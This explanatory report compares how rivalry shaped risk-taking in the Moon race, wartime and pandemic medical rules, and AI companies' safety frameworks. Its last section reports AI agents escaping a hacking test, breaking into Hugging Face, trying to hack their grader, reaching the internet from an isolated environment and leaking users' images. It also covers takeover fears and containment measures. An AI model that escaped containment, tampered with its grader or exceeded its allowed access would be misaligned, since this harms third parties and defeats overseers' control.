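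NASA slowed its launches once the race ended. It launched Apollo 8, 9, 10 and 11 about two months apart, but after the landing in July 1969 it waited four months to launch Apollo 12 and another five to launch Apollo 13. The first view predicts this slowdown, but it fits either explanation because NASA beat the Soviet Union and met Kennedy's deadline on the same day.

Another way is to compare how long each programme waited after a fatal accident before it flew another crew.

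| Accident | Next crewed flight | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, January 1967 | October 1968 | 20 months |
| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | October 1968 | 18 months |
| Soyuz 11, June 1971 | September 1973 | 27 months |
| Challenger, January 1986 | September 1988 | 32 months |
| Columbia, February 2003 | July 2005 | Nearly 30 months |

The pauses during the Moon race were the shortest, which may be a sign that the rival mattered. But the repairs also differed from accident to accident, and after Soyuz 11 the Soviets lost new space stations that their crews would have visited. It is more surprising that both sides waited so long after their 1967 accidents. NASA had 35 months left to meet Kennedy's deadline and spent 20 of them without flying a crew.

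Fear of losing to a rival gave managers a reason to hurry, but it can also justify such a pause, because another dead crew could have made either side lose the race. Ross-Nazzal reports that many people think NASA might have missed the deadline without the fire, which forced the agency to fix the capsule.

The Soviets held back again in late 1968, with much more to lose by waiting. Their uncrewed Zond 5 had flown around the Moon in September, and the cosmonaut Alexei Leonov later told Anders that he had been chosen for a flight that would have beaten Apollo 8. His superiors did not let him go. In November Zond 6 lost its air on the way home and crashed. The Soviet leaders gave up their last chance to be first around the Moon rather than risk a crew in a spacecraft that was still failing its tests.

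### Back to the Moon, with China

China plans to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030, so NASA, whose Artemis programme has a similar goal, again has a rival. When the first Artemis capsule returned from an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, chunks of charred material had broken off its heat shield.

NASA decided to keep the same kind of heat shield for Artemis II, which would carry four people, but to change the capsule's re-entry path. On the first flight, the capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and descended again. Engineers expected a gentler rise on the new path to reduce the damage to the shield. Howard Hu, the capsule programme's manager, said in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that the shield might still lose some charred material. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on an independent review team, called it a "deviant heat shield" that NASA would not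 want to give its crews, but he thought the agency understood the problem, KQ2 reported.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, objected that NASA had not first tried the new path without a crew, according to Scientific American. He attended a meeting with NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, on 8 January 2026, and writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman began by declaring the decision final. Isaacman told reporters that day that NASA had "full confidence" in the shield because of rigorous analysis (Ars Technica, *NASA chief reviews Orion heat shield, expresses “full confidence” in it*, 2026). The head of the review team argued in The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that the critics had lacked some of the information.

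NASA defended the shield on engineering grounds, not by pointing to China. The decision to fly it with a crew saved time, but NASA also accepted long delays. The investigation of the shield helped to push the flight from late 2024 to September 2025, as The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* describes, and the flight later slipped again. Hydrogen leaks then prevented a launch in February 2026, as The Space Review's *Accelerating Artemis* reports.

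Artemis II took off on 1 April 2026, carried its crew around the Moon and brought them home safely. Camarda and other critics had not expected a disaster, but according to TechSpot they feared that a safe flight would convince NASA that its way of managing risk was sound when NASA might partly have been lucky. The safe return supports NASA's analysis but cannot rule out the critics' worry, since shuttles had also returned many times with damaged seals and foam strikes.

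Isaacman now talks about China much as officials in the 1960s talked about the Soviet Union. In October 2026 he spoke of a "new space race" and cited the nine months between Apollo 7 and Apollo 11 as a model, though he also said NASA would not compromise safety, according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* (2026). Yet NASA has added a test to the programme. Artemis III, which was going to land on the Moon, will now stay in Earth orbit and practise docking with landers built by SpaceX and Blue Origin. The landing has moved to Artemis IV, in 2028. NASA will choose between the landers only after testing them, CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports.

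*Artemis III отстаёт на 90 дней* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Artemis III has slipped by about 90 days, to the summer of 2027, and that the landing may have only one launch opportunity left in 2028. *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026) notes that NASA still had no firm date for Artemis III in late October.

President Trump's order of December 2025 set 2028 as the target for a US Moon landing, and his term ends in January 2029. China aims to land by the end of 2029. If Artemis falls further behind, NASA may have to choose between dropping a test to meet the president's date and keeping the test, missing that date but still possibly landing before China. Meeting the deadline and beating the rival would then call for different decisions, a conflict Apollo's managers never faced.

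## Does threat change the rules themselves? Medicine in war

Medical regulators set written rules for how much evidence a drug or vaccine needs before doctors can use it, and for when a patient may refuse it. If fear of an enemy makes officials accept more risk, the change should show in these rules as well as in what officials do. Unlike weapons, medicine also lets us compare fear of an enemy with fear of a disease, because an outbreak can frighten a government when no enemy is involved.

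### The yellow fever vaccine of 1942

Yellow fever is a deadly disease that mosquitoes spread in parts of Africa and South America. In the 1930s James Simmons, an American army doctor, began to fear that an enemy might spread it on purpose. Hoyt (2006), in *Vaccine Innovation*, traces his concern to a posting in Panama in 1934. George Merck, in *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*, records Simmons's 1937 warning that enemies might drop infected insects on American territory. In 1939 a Japanese army doctor asked scientists at the Rockefeller Institute in New York for the virus. They refused, and a stranger then tried to bribe a technician for a sample.

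The Army also had ordinary medical reasons to vaccinate. In January 1941 its Surgeon General recommended vaccinating all troops in the American tropics. According to the Army's medical history, *Personal Health Measures and Immunization*, he expected to send soldiers to South American countries that had the disease, and thought it might also reach new areas through travel or "willful introduction by enemy action". Most scientists at a government meeting in 1940 did not consider a biological attack a significant threat, but by February 1942 an expert committee considered one "distinctly feasible".

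By then Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor, and Time reported that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had ordered vaccination for the entire Army. Thomas, Lorenzetti and Spragins (2013), in *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s*, explain that commanders might have to move troops quickly between continents and did not know whether Japan would invade places with yellow fever. But Japan had no plans to send troops to Africa or South America, and *The Absence of Yellow Fever in Asia* reports that its army did not have infectious virus.

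The Rockefeller Foundation gave the armed forces the vaccine for free. It contained a weakened living virus, grown in chick embryos and mixed with human serum, the clear liquid that separates from clotted blood. The serum kept the virus alive. The virus died quickly in salt water, and a vaccine with too little living virus did not work. Human serum also caused fewer reactions than animal serum.

Some donors had hepatitis B, a virus that attacks the liver and can persist in the blood of people who feel well. The Foundation's staff pooled serum from many donors, so one person's blood could end up in several hundred thousand doses. Heating the serum for an hour did not make it safe. Jaundice, a yellowing of the skin caused by liver disease, appeared two to five months after the injection. By March 1942, when doctors noticed the outbreak, the Foundation had distributed about 7 million doses.

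About 50,000 soldiers fell ill. *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis* (1987) reports blood tests done in 1985 on 597 veterans. The tests found signs of past hepatitis B in 97 per cent of those who had received suspect vaccine and become jaundiced, 76 per cent of those who had received it and stayed well, and 13 per cent of those who had received a later vaccine without serum. The study estimated that the suspect vaccine might have infected about 330,000 people. Thomas and colleagues cite a count of 84 deaths among 49,233 hepatitis patients in 1942, and an average hospital stay of 49 days.

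### What the vaccine's makers knew

The fullest account of the warnings is in *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States* (Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues, 1944). Wilbur Sawyer ran the division of the Rockefeller Foundation that made the vaccine, so he was investigating his own organisation. He and his colleagues acknowledge knowing of earlier outbreaks. In England, 89 of 3,100 people vaccinated against yellow fever by 1938 had developed jaundice. In Brazil, three batches of vaccine had caused outbreaks in 1939 and 1940 that killed at least 32 people. The Brazilian laboratory then removed human serum from its vaccine and saw no jaundice among the next 200,000 people it vaccinated.

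According to *The 1942 Massive Contamination of Yellow Fever Vaccine*, scientists in Rio de Janeiro traced the contamination to serum but could not persuade their American colleagues, who distrusted warnings from a country they thought less developed. The paper attributes what followed to scientific arrogance.

Sawyer and colleagues reply that the evidence against serum was unconvincing at the time. Investigators in England and Brazil had blamed the stock of yellow fever virus more than the serum, because they thought the stock had picked up a second virus in the laboratory. The Americans therefore chose a stock from Colombia, where doctors had given 600,000 people a vaccine that also contained human serum, without any jaundice. The vaccine without serum had problems too. In 1941 some Brazilians who received it developed inflammation of the brain, which investigators later blamed on the strain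 of virus. The British group that first suggested serum as a source of infection kept using it until January 1943.

The makers therefore accepted a small risk of jaundice that they thought they had dealt with, but they did not recognise the danger from healthy donors, although they could have. Thomas and colleagues list reports, going back to 1885, of jaundice after injections of human material, and argue that a proper literature search would have prevented the epidemic.

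The war does much more to explain how many people received the vaccine than what was in it. In June 1940 the government's advisers asked for a stock of 100,000 doses, but in March 1942 alone the Foundation supplied nearly 1.3 million. Each new batch brought another chance of including an infected donor. Nine of the 117 batches the Army received accounted for 88 per cent of the cases Sawyer's team could trace. The Navy used vaccine from the same laboratory but had little jaundice because it happened to receive very little from those batches.

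Sawyer was at first optimistic that the vaccine was not to blame, according to the National Library of Medicine. But on 15 April 1942, less than four weeks after his team flew to California to investigate, the Surgeon General stopped the use of the Foundation's vaccine. From June the Army received only vaccine without serum, and no more jaundice followed. The Army also went back to vaccinating only troops whose posting or route put them at risk. It became more careful at the height of the war with Japan, when the enemy was as frightening as ever. No American soldier caught yellow fever, but that owed little to the vaccine, because few if any came close to an outbreak.

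### Drugs without consent in the Gulf War

In 1942 the Army gave a vaccine that its medical advisers considered safe, and nobody changed the safety rules to allow it, but in 1990 the US government did change a safety rule.

Iraq had used nerve gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and American troops were preparing to drive its army out of Kuwait. The Pentagon wanted to give them a botulinum toxin vaccine and pyridostigmine bromide, a pill that protects some of the body's supply of an enzyme that the nerve agent soman destroys. Doctors had prescribed the pill for a muscle disease since the 1950s, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved neither product for protecting soldiers. Researchers could not ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas to test the pill.

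Anyone taking an unapproved drug normally has to give informed consent. The Pentagon argued that requiring consent was not feasible in combat, because a soldier who refused protection and collapsed in a gas attack would endanger the whole unit. In an interim rule of 21 December 1990, the FDA agreed to waive consent in some combat situations "without regard to any individual's personal preference". The Pentagon had to justify each request in writing, and an ethics board had to approve it. The rule took effect immediately because the military operation was urgent.

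The waiver is much clearer evidence than the 1942 vaccine that an enemy can change a rule. Nerve gas has no natural outbreaks, and officials cited the military threat at the time. However, they presented the waiver as protection for the soldiers who would lose the right to refuse, so the enemy's weapons created the waiver's expected benefit as well as the hurry.

Whether the pill would protect anyone depended on which gas Iraq used. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued in its *Statement on Petition to Repeal DOD/FDA Regulation* that the pill might make the antidotes soldiers would inject after an attack less effective against two other nerve agents, sarin and VX. The group sued on behalf of an anonymous soldier on 11 January 1991, six days before the air war began. A judge dismissed the case within three weeks. In July the appeals court ruled in *Doe v. Sullivan* that courts could review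 the rule, but that the FDA had acted within its powers.

About 250,000 troops took the pills, and about 8,000 received the botulinum vaccine, which commanders ultimately made voluntary. Iraq did not attack them with either weapon. The armed forces kept poor records of who took what, and many soldiers never received the information the FDA had required. Veterans later suspected the pills of causing chronic illness. A federal advisory committee concluded in 2008 that the pills were a cause, but reviews by the National Academies found the evidence insufficient.

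The rule stayed in force for more than eight years after Iraq's defeat, which suggests that the Iraqi threat alone did not sustain it. The military's poor handling of the drugs did more to tighten the rule than the end of the war did. In 1998 Congress decided that only the president could waive a service member's consent to an unapproved drug, and in October 1999 the FDA revoked the old rule and issued a new one with stricter conditions. William Raub, a health official, told Congress that the new limits aimed to give troops "the best protection possible".

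### Refusing the anthrax vaccine

In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had put anthrax bacteria into bombs and missile warheads. Three years later the Pentagon began a programme to vaccinate all 2.4 million of its personnel. It did not ask for their consent, because federal regulators had licensed the vaccine in 1970. That licence was mainly for people who might catch anthrax through the skin from animal hides and wool, whereas the military feared that soldiers would inhale a cloud of spores.

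Hundreds of service members refused the vaccine, and the military disciplined or discharged many of them. Some doubted its safety, and others questioned whether a licence based on data from mill workers covered its use against a biological attack. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, which made the threat seem more real. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the Army's biodefence programme, but he died before a trial.

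In December 2003 Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled that using the anthrax vaccine to protect against inhaled anthrax was experimental. Without consent or a presidential waiver, he wrote, the government "cannot demand that members of the armed forces also serve as guinea pigs". Eight days later the FDA declared the vaccine effective regardless of how a person was infected. In October 2004 the judge threw out that decision because the agency had not properly consulted the public, and he stopped compulsory vaccination again. The limits Congress had set after the Gulf War held even while American troops were fighting in Iraq.

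### Smallpox and the war with Iraq

Smallpox had not infected anyone naturally since 1977, so in 2002 the only reason to vaccinate people in advance was that someone might release it deliberately or by accident. American officials feared that Iraq had kept a secret stock. On 13 December, President George W. Bush ordered vaccination for troops going to high-risk areas and asked about half a million health and emergency workers to volunteer for it.

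| | Military | Civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Compulsory for selected troops | Voluntary |
| People vaccinated | 450,293 by late May 2003 | 37,901 during 2003 |
| Reported cases of heart inflammation | 37 | 21 |
| Rate | About 1 in 12,000 | About 1 in 1,800 |

The two rates are not directly comparable, because the programmes vaccinated different people and counted cases differently. Doctors already knew that the vaccine killed roughly one first-time recipient in a million, but they had not expected so much heart inflammation from a vaccine that Americans had used for generations. Ten civilians also had heart attacks or chest pain from poor blood supply, though investigators could not establish that the vaccine caused them. In March 2003 health officials told people with heart disease not to volunteer.

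Smallpox kills about 30 per cent of unprotected people who catch it. If the vaccine protects completely and kills one person in a million, getting it before exposure reduces the risk of death for anyone whose chance of catching smallpox is above about 1 in 300,000. A soldier on the way to Iraq could easily believe the chance was that high, but a nurse in Ohio might not, especially as vaccination within a few days of exposure usually prevents the disease or makes it milder.

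Civilians had other reasons to refuse. Congress protected vaccine makers and hospitals from lawsuits in November 2002, but did not create a compensation fund for injured volunteers until April 2003. Leaders who believed in the threat could order soldiers to be vaccinated, but most civilians who heard the same warnings refused.

American forces found no smallpox in Iraq. The civilian programme almost stopped, as we would expect if fear of Iraq was behind it. The military kept vaccinating for many years and reached more than two million people, partly because it also suspected North Korea of having the virus.

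An earlier vaccination programme suggests that governments can behave in much the same way when they fear only a disease. In 1976 a new strain of influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. The government feared a pandemic, protected vaccine makers from lawsuits, and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The smallpox programme depended on there being an enemy, but its hurry, legal protection and unexpected side effect were not unique to it.

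### When the law counts the threat

Congress created emergency use authorisation in 2003 for military emergencies and extended it to civilian ones in 2004. It lets the FDA release an unapproved product, or an approved product for a new purpose.

An official must first find that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The defence secretary can do so when American forces face a heightened risk of attack, the homeland security secretary when the country does, and the health secretary for a public health emergency that could affect national security or Americans abroad. Since 2013, a finding that a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent is a "material threat" has also been enough, even without an emergency.

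The health secretary then declares that the finding justifies emergency authorisations, and the FDA examines each product. The danger must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The evidence must make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". Ordinary approval requires "substantial evidence" that the product works, which usually means well-controlled trials.

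Finally, the FDA has to conclude that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks. If the declaration rests on a material threat, the law requires the agency to take that threat into account, so it can authorize a more doubtful drug when the weapon is more frightening. The law sets no maximum probability of harm, so it mainly allows officials to accept uncertainty, much as leaders do when they skip a test.

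The FDA issued its first emergency authorisation in January 2005, for the anthrax vaccine that Judge Sullivan had blocked. The Pentagon had found a significant potential for a military emergency, but the authorisation let every service member refuse the vaccine without punishment. At the end of that year the FDA again declared the vaccine effective against inhaled anthrax, this time after public consultation. Compulsory vaccination later resumed for troops in high-risk areas.

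Congress wrote the law with attacks in mind, but officials have used it far more against natural disease. During COVID-19 they authorised hundreds of tests, as well as drugs and vaccines. In March 2020 the FDA authorised two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, on little evidence, and withdrew the authorisation in June after trial results suggested that they did not help. Thousands of people were dying and doctors had little else to offer, which is enough to explain that mistake without a foreign rival.

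### Sputnik V and the trials that others waited for

The COVID-19 pandemic led to an international contest to develop vaccines. On 11 August 2020, Russia became the first country to register one for general use, after two small studies with 76 volunteers in total and before its large trial had begun. An emergency decree from April had relaxed the usual requirements. An association of companies that run clinical trials in Russia had asked the health ministry to wait.

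The pandemic can explain the decree, but Russian officials were also open about wanting to beat other countries to a vaccine. They named it Sputnik V after the satellite that the Soviet Union launched ahead of the Americans in 1957. Kirill Dmitriev, head of the state fund that paid for the vaccine, compared it to the satellite launch and predicted that Russia would again be first.

Early registration gained Russia little time. The certificate did not allow wide distribution until January 2021, and although the government moved this forward, mass vaccination in Moscow did not begin until 5 December 2020. Britain began three days later with a vaccine that had completed its main trial. An early analysis of Russia's large trial, published in February 2021, put Sputnik V's effectiveness at 91.6 per cent, though outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data. The vaccine probably worked,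 but the officials who registered it in August 2020 could not have known that. In a February 2021 poll, 62 per cent of Russians said they were not willing to take it, and the rushed approval may have been one reason.

The United States also wanted to be first, and President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. On 8 September the heads of nine American and European companies promised not to seek approval or emergency authorisation until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. In October, despite resistance from the White House, the FDA published a requirement that companies follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose. This made authorisation before the election practically impossible. The FDA authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December, after a trial with about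 44,000 people.

The FDA was asking for more than the emergency law required because the vaccines would go to healthy people. A serious side effect that affects 1 in 100,000 people, too rare to show up among 76 volunteers, would harm 2,000 people if 200 million took the vaccine. The companies also risked lasting damage to their reputations. But the delay put lives at risk too, since by November the disease was killing more than a thousand Americans a day.

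Russia and the United States were competing to produce the first vaccine against the same disease, yet Russia loosened its standard while the United States tightened its own. Rivalry alone cannot explain both decisions. American regulators and companies were independent enough to resist the president and had to persuade a public that could refuse vaccination, whereas in Russia the state financed, developed and approved the vaccine.

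### What American rules require now

The emergency law still requires the same steps, but in 2017 Congress widened the military part to cover other imminent, life-threatening dangers to American forces. The Pentagon had sought the power to authorise unapproved products itself, but the FDA kept the final decision and had to work faster on military requests. In 2018 the FDA authorised freeze-dried plasma for treating wounded soldiers, whose main danger was bleeding to death before they reached a hospital.

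An authorisation ends when the health secretary ends the declaration or the FDA withdraws the authorisation, as the FDA did for the COVID-19 vaccines in August 2025. While an authorisation is in force, the FDA must try to ensure that people know that the product is unapproved, that they can refuse it, and what its benefits and risks are. The president can remove a service member's right to refuse, but only by stating in writing that allowing refusal would not be in the interests of national security. No president did so for COVID-19. The Pentagon made vaccination compulsory in August 2021, the day after the FDA gave a COVID-19 vaccine full approval.

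## Have AI companies loosened their safety commitments because of rivals?

AI companies have mostly written their own safety rules, unlike drug companies, which have to follow a regulator's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework setting out the dangers the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. All three have revised their frameworks, so we can see when they weakened a promise and what reason they gave.

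### What they first promised

OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, published a charter in April 2018. It feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The promise might take effect once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

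In most race models, a team cuts its precautions when a rival comes close. OpenAI promised instead to stop racing and help the rival, unless the rival was a company or country it distrusted. OpenAI would decide which projects deserved its help. A trusted rival's victory would do little harm, so L in the threshold formula, p* = qL / D, is small, and there is little reason to take risks to prevent that victory.

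In June 2018, Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Its employees had protested against a Pentagon project that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage.

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the original version, it committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including these three and China's Zhipu AI, promised to define an intolerable level of risk. They also promised that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. They made no exception for a company whose competitors went ahead.

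Anthropic's policy had an exception from the start. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

### What they changed

The table lists the main changes that weakened a promise or made it conditional. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to trace because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of every version since 2023.

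| Date and company | Before | After | Reason given | Rival named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Retest a model after three months of improvements | Retest after six months | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones | Nobody |
| October 2024, Anthropic | Might loosen rules in an emergency caused by a rogue state | Might lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without them | Its own models would add little to the danger | Other developers |
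| February 2025, Google | No AI for weapons | No list of banned uses | Global competition for AI leadership | Countries, none by name |
| February 2025, Google DeepMind | Hold back a model or add checks if safeguards are not ready | Use of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar rules | Some safeguards do little for society unless everyone uses them | Other organisations |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Fixed limits on the risk of any model it released | May adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The danger to the public would already have changed | Other developers |
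| May 2025, Anthropic | Guard models against theft by all but the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | No need to guard against any sophisticated insider | Such theft added little to the dangers in question | Nobody |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Delay if clearly ahead, or to match competitors with strong safeguards | Unclear test results, politics, and steps one company cannot take alone | Other developers |
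| April 2026, OpenAI | Stop competing with a trusted project close to AGI | Promise missing from new principles | Its chief executive wanted no one to control AGI alone | Nobody |

Google is the only company in the table that gave competition between countries as its reason. On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that a global competition for AI leadership was under way and that democracies should lead, but they did not name China. They replaced the ban on weapons with a promise of human oversight and respect for international law. Two weeks earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones, and technology shares had fallen sharply, but the timing is the only evidence linking that release to Google's decision.

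Google also had a commercial motive, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced defence partnerships in late 2024. Dropping the pledge is also weak evidence about accident risk, because weapons are intended to cause harm. Google widened the range of things it was willing to build, which is different from accepting a higher chance that they would go wrong.

Google DeepMind revised its safety framework on the same day. The company wrote about other organisations, not countries, so again only the timing links the change to China. The next revision, in September 2025, tightened the framework on several points. For example, it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

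Before using its April 2025 exception, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A Chinese company would count as "another frontier AI developer" under the exception. A month earlier, OpenAI had told the US government that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrowing. Competition with China is therefore a plausible reason for the change, but OpenAI did not give it as one.

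The exceptions at OpenAI and Anthropic rest on the argument that one company's safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because a criminal whom one company turns away can go to another, but much less so for accidents. If two companies each run an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 9.75 per cent. The second company adds 4.75 percentage points to the risk, almost as much as the 5 points it would add if it were the only company.

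OpenAI's charter promise to help a safer project may have lapsed without a formal withdrawal. Euronews (2026) reported that the company's new principles no longer included the promise, although the charter was still on its website in June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology widely. That may explain why the principles put less weight on AGI, but not why OpenAI would drop the promise. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company had also removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit business, which suggests that investors influenced the change more than a rival did.

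### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company weakening a safety promise because of competitors. Williams and Freund call it the most significant update to the policy so far in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will wait, as long as it believes it has a significant lead, until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If the race is close and even one competitor is careless, Anthropic does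 not firmly promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" doing so.

The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in much the same way when everyone's capability is known. It can be only as safe as its lead allows.

Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic was therefore responding to what it expected competitors to do when it weakened its promise.

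In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not call the risk low, but those results did not prove the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation and towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company could not meet some of the stricter requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

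Better knowledge of what was feasible cannot explain the change by itself. Under the old policy, a company that could not build the necessary safeguards had to pause. Learning that the safeguards might be impossible was therefore a reason to expect a long pause. It became a reason to drop the promise only because Anthropic thought that pausing while rivals continued would do harm or require too great a sacrifice. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

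In the announcement, Anthropic described its competitors as AI developers in general and did not mention China. But the company has argued elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, so it does fear a Chinese lead. China may also have influenced the rewrite indirectly, since fear of China is one reason American politicians came to prefer competitiveness to regulation.

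*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now thought no company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic can reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the 2024 version already had an exception for reckless competitors. Anthropic also took on new duties, such as publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, letting outside experts review it.

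### OpenAI stops training, twice

A few months later, companies began to slow down while the competition was as fierce as ever.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes OpenAI officials as caught unaware, so they had not recognised the risk.

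On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). This mattered because OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for "Critical" models during development, but for less dangerous models only before release.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the break-in and Astra's possible rating as the company's reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it was preparing to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

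This was a heavy burden for a company that was behind. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business report, estimates that the new monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. It adds that OpenAI's investors were already disappointed, because the company had earned $6.7 billion between April and June while Anthropic had earned more than $11.5 billion. Some race models predict that a competitor in this position will take more risk, but OpenAI stopped part of its training.

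There are reasons to be cautious about this example. Altman still expected to release new models soon, and Astra was out by 11 September. Some people online suspected that OpenAI was using "safety" as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders could not check. OpenAI was also under political pressure. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate.

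OpenAI's second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. The company stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got out of an isolated test environment and reached the internet. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, adds that OpenAI had disclosed other incidents, in which agents leaked users' images and probed government websites.

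OpenAI changed its procedures as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers of the most advanced models should have to document their safety before continuing such training. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how OpenAI had moved its training offline and used its strongest models to look for ways to escape it. The models found some, including new routes to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November OpenAI could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

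Both pauses followed incidents, with no easing of the competition beforehand. The incidents may only have persuaded OpenAI's leaders that the risk was higher than they had thought, without lowering the amount of risk they would accept. Still, the pauses show that strong competition did not lead OpenAI to accept every danger it knew about.

### Pacing the frontier, as long as China stays behind

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), echoed the warning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Public attention grew quickly. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie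 promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked to his staff about arranging a voluntary pause with rival companies.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been speeding up the development of new AI since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly behaved agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by the night of 12 September, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

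Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, a common limit on how fast companies in democracies progress, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. In October it announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now had access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with four outside groups.

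Amodei did not offer to slow Anthropic down alone. He thought companies could slow down together, but only by as much as the democracies lead Chinese projects (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and he expected Chinese projects to take risks that American companies were carefully preventing. This is the reasoning behind Tan's "saviour premium", the extra reason to stay ahead of a rival because of its supposed carelessness.

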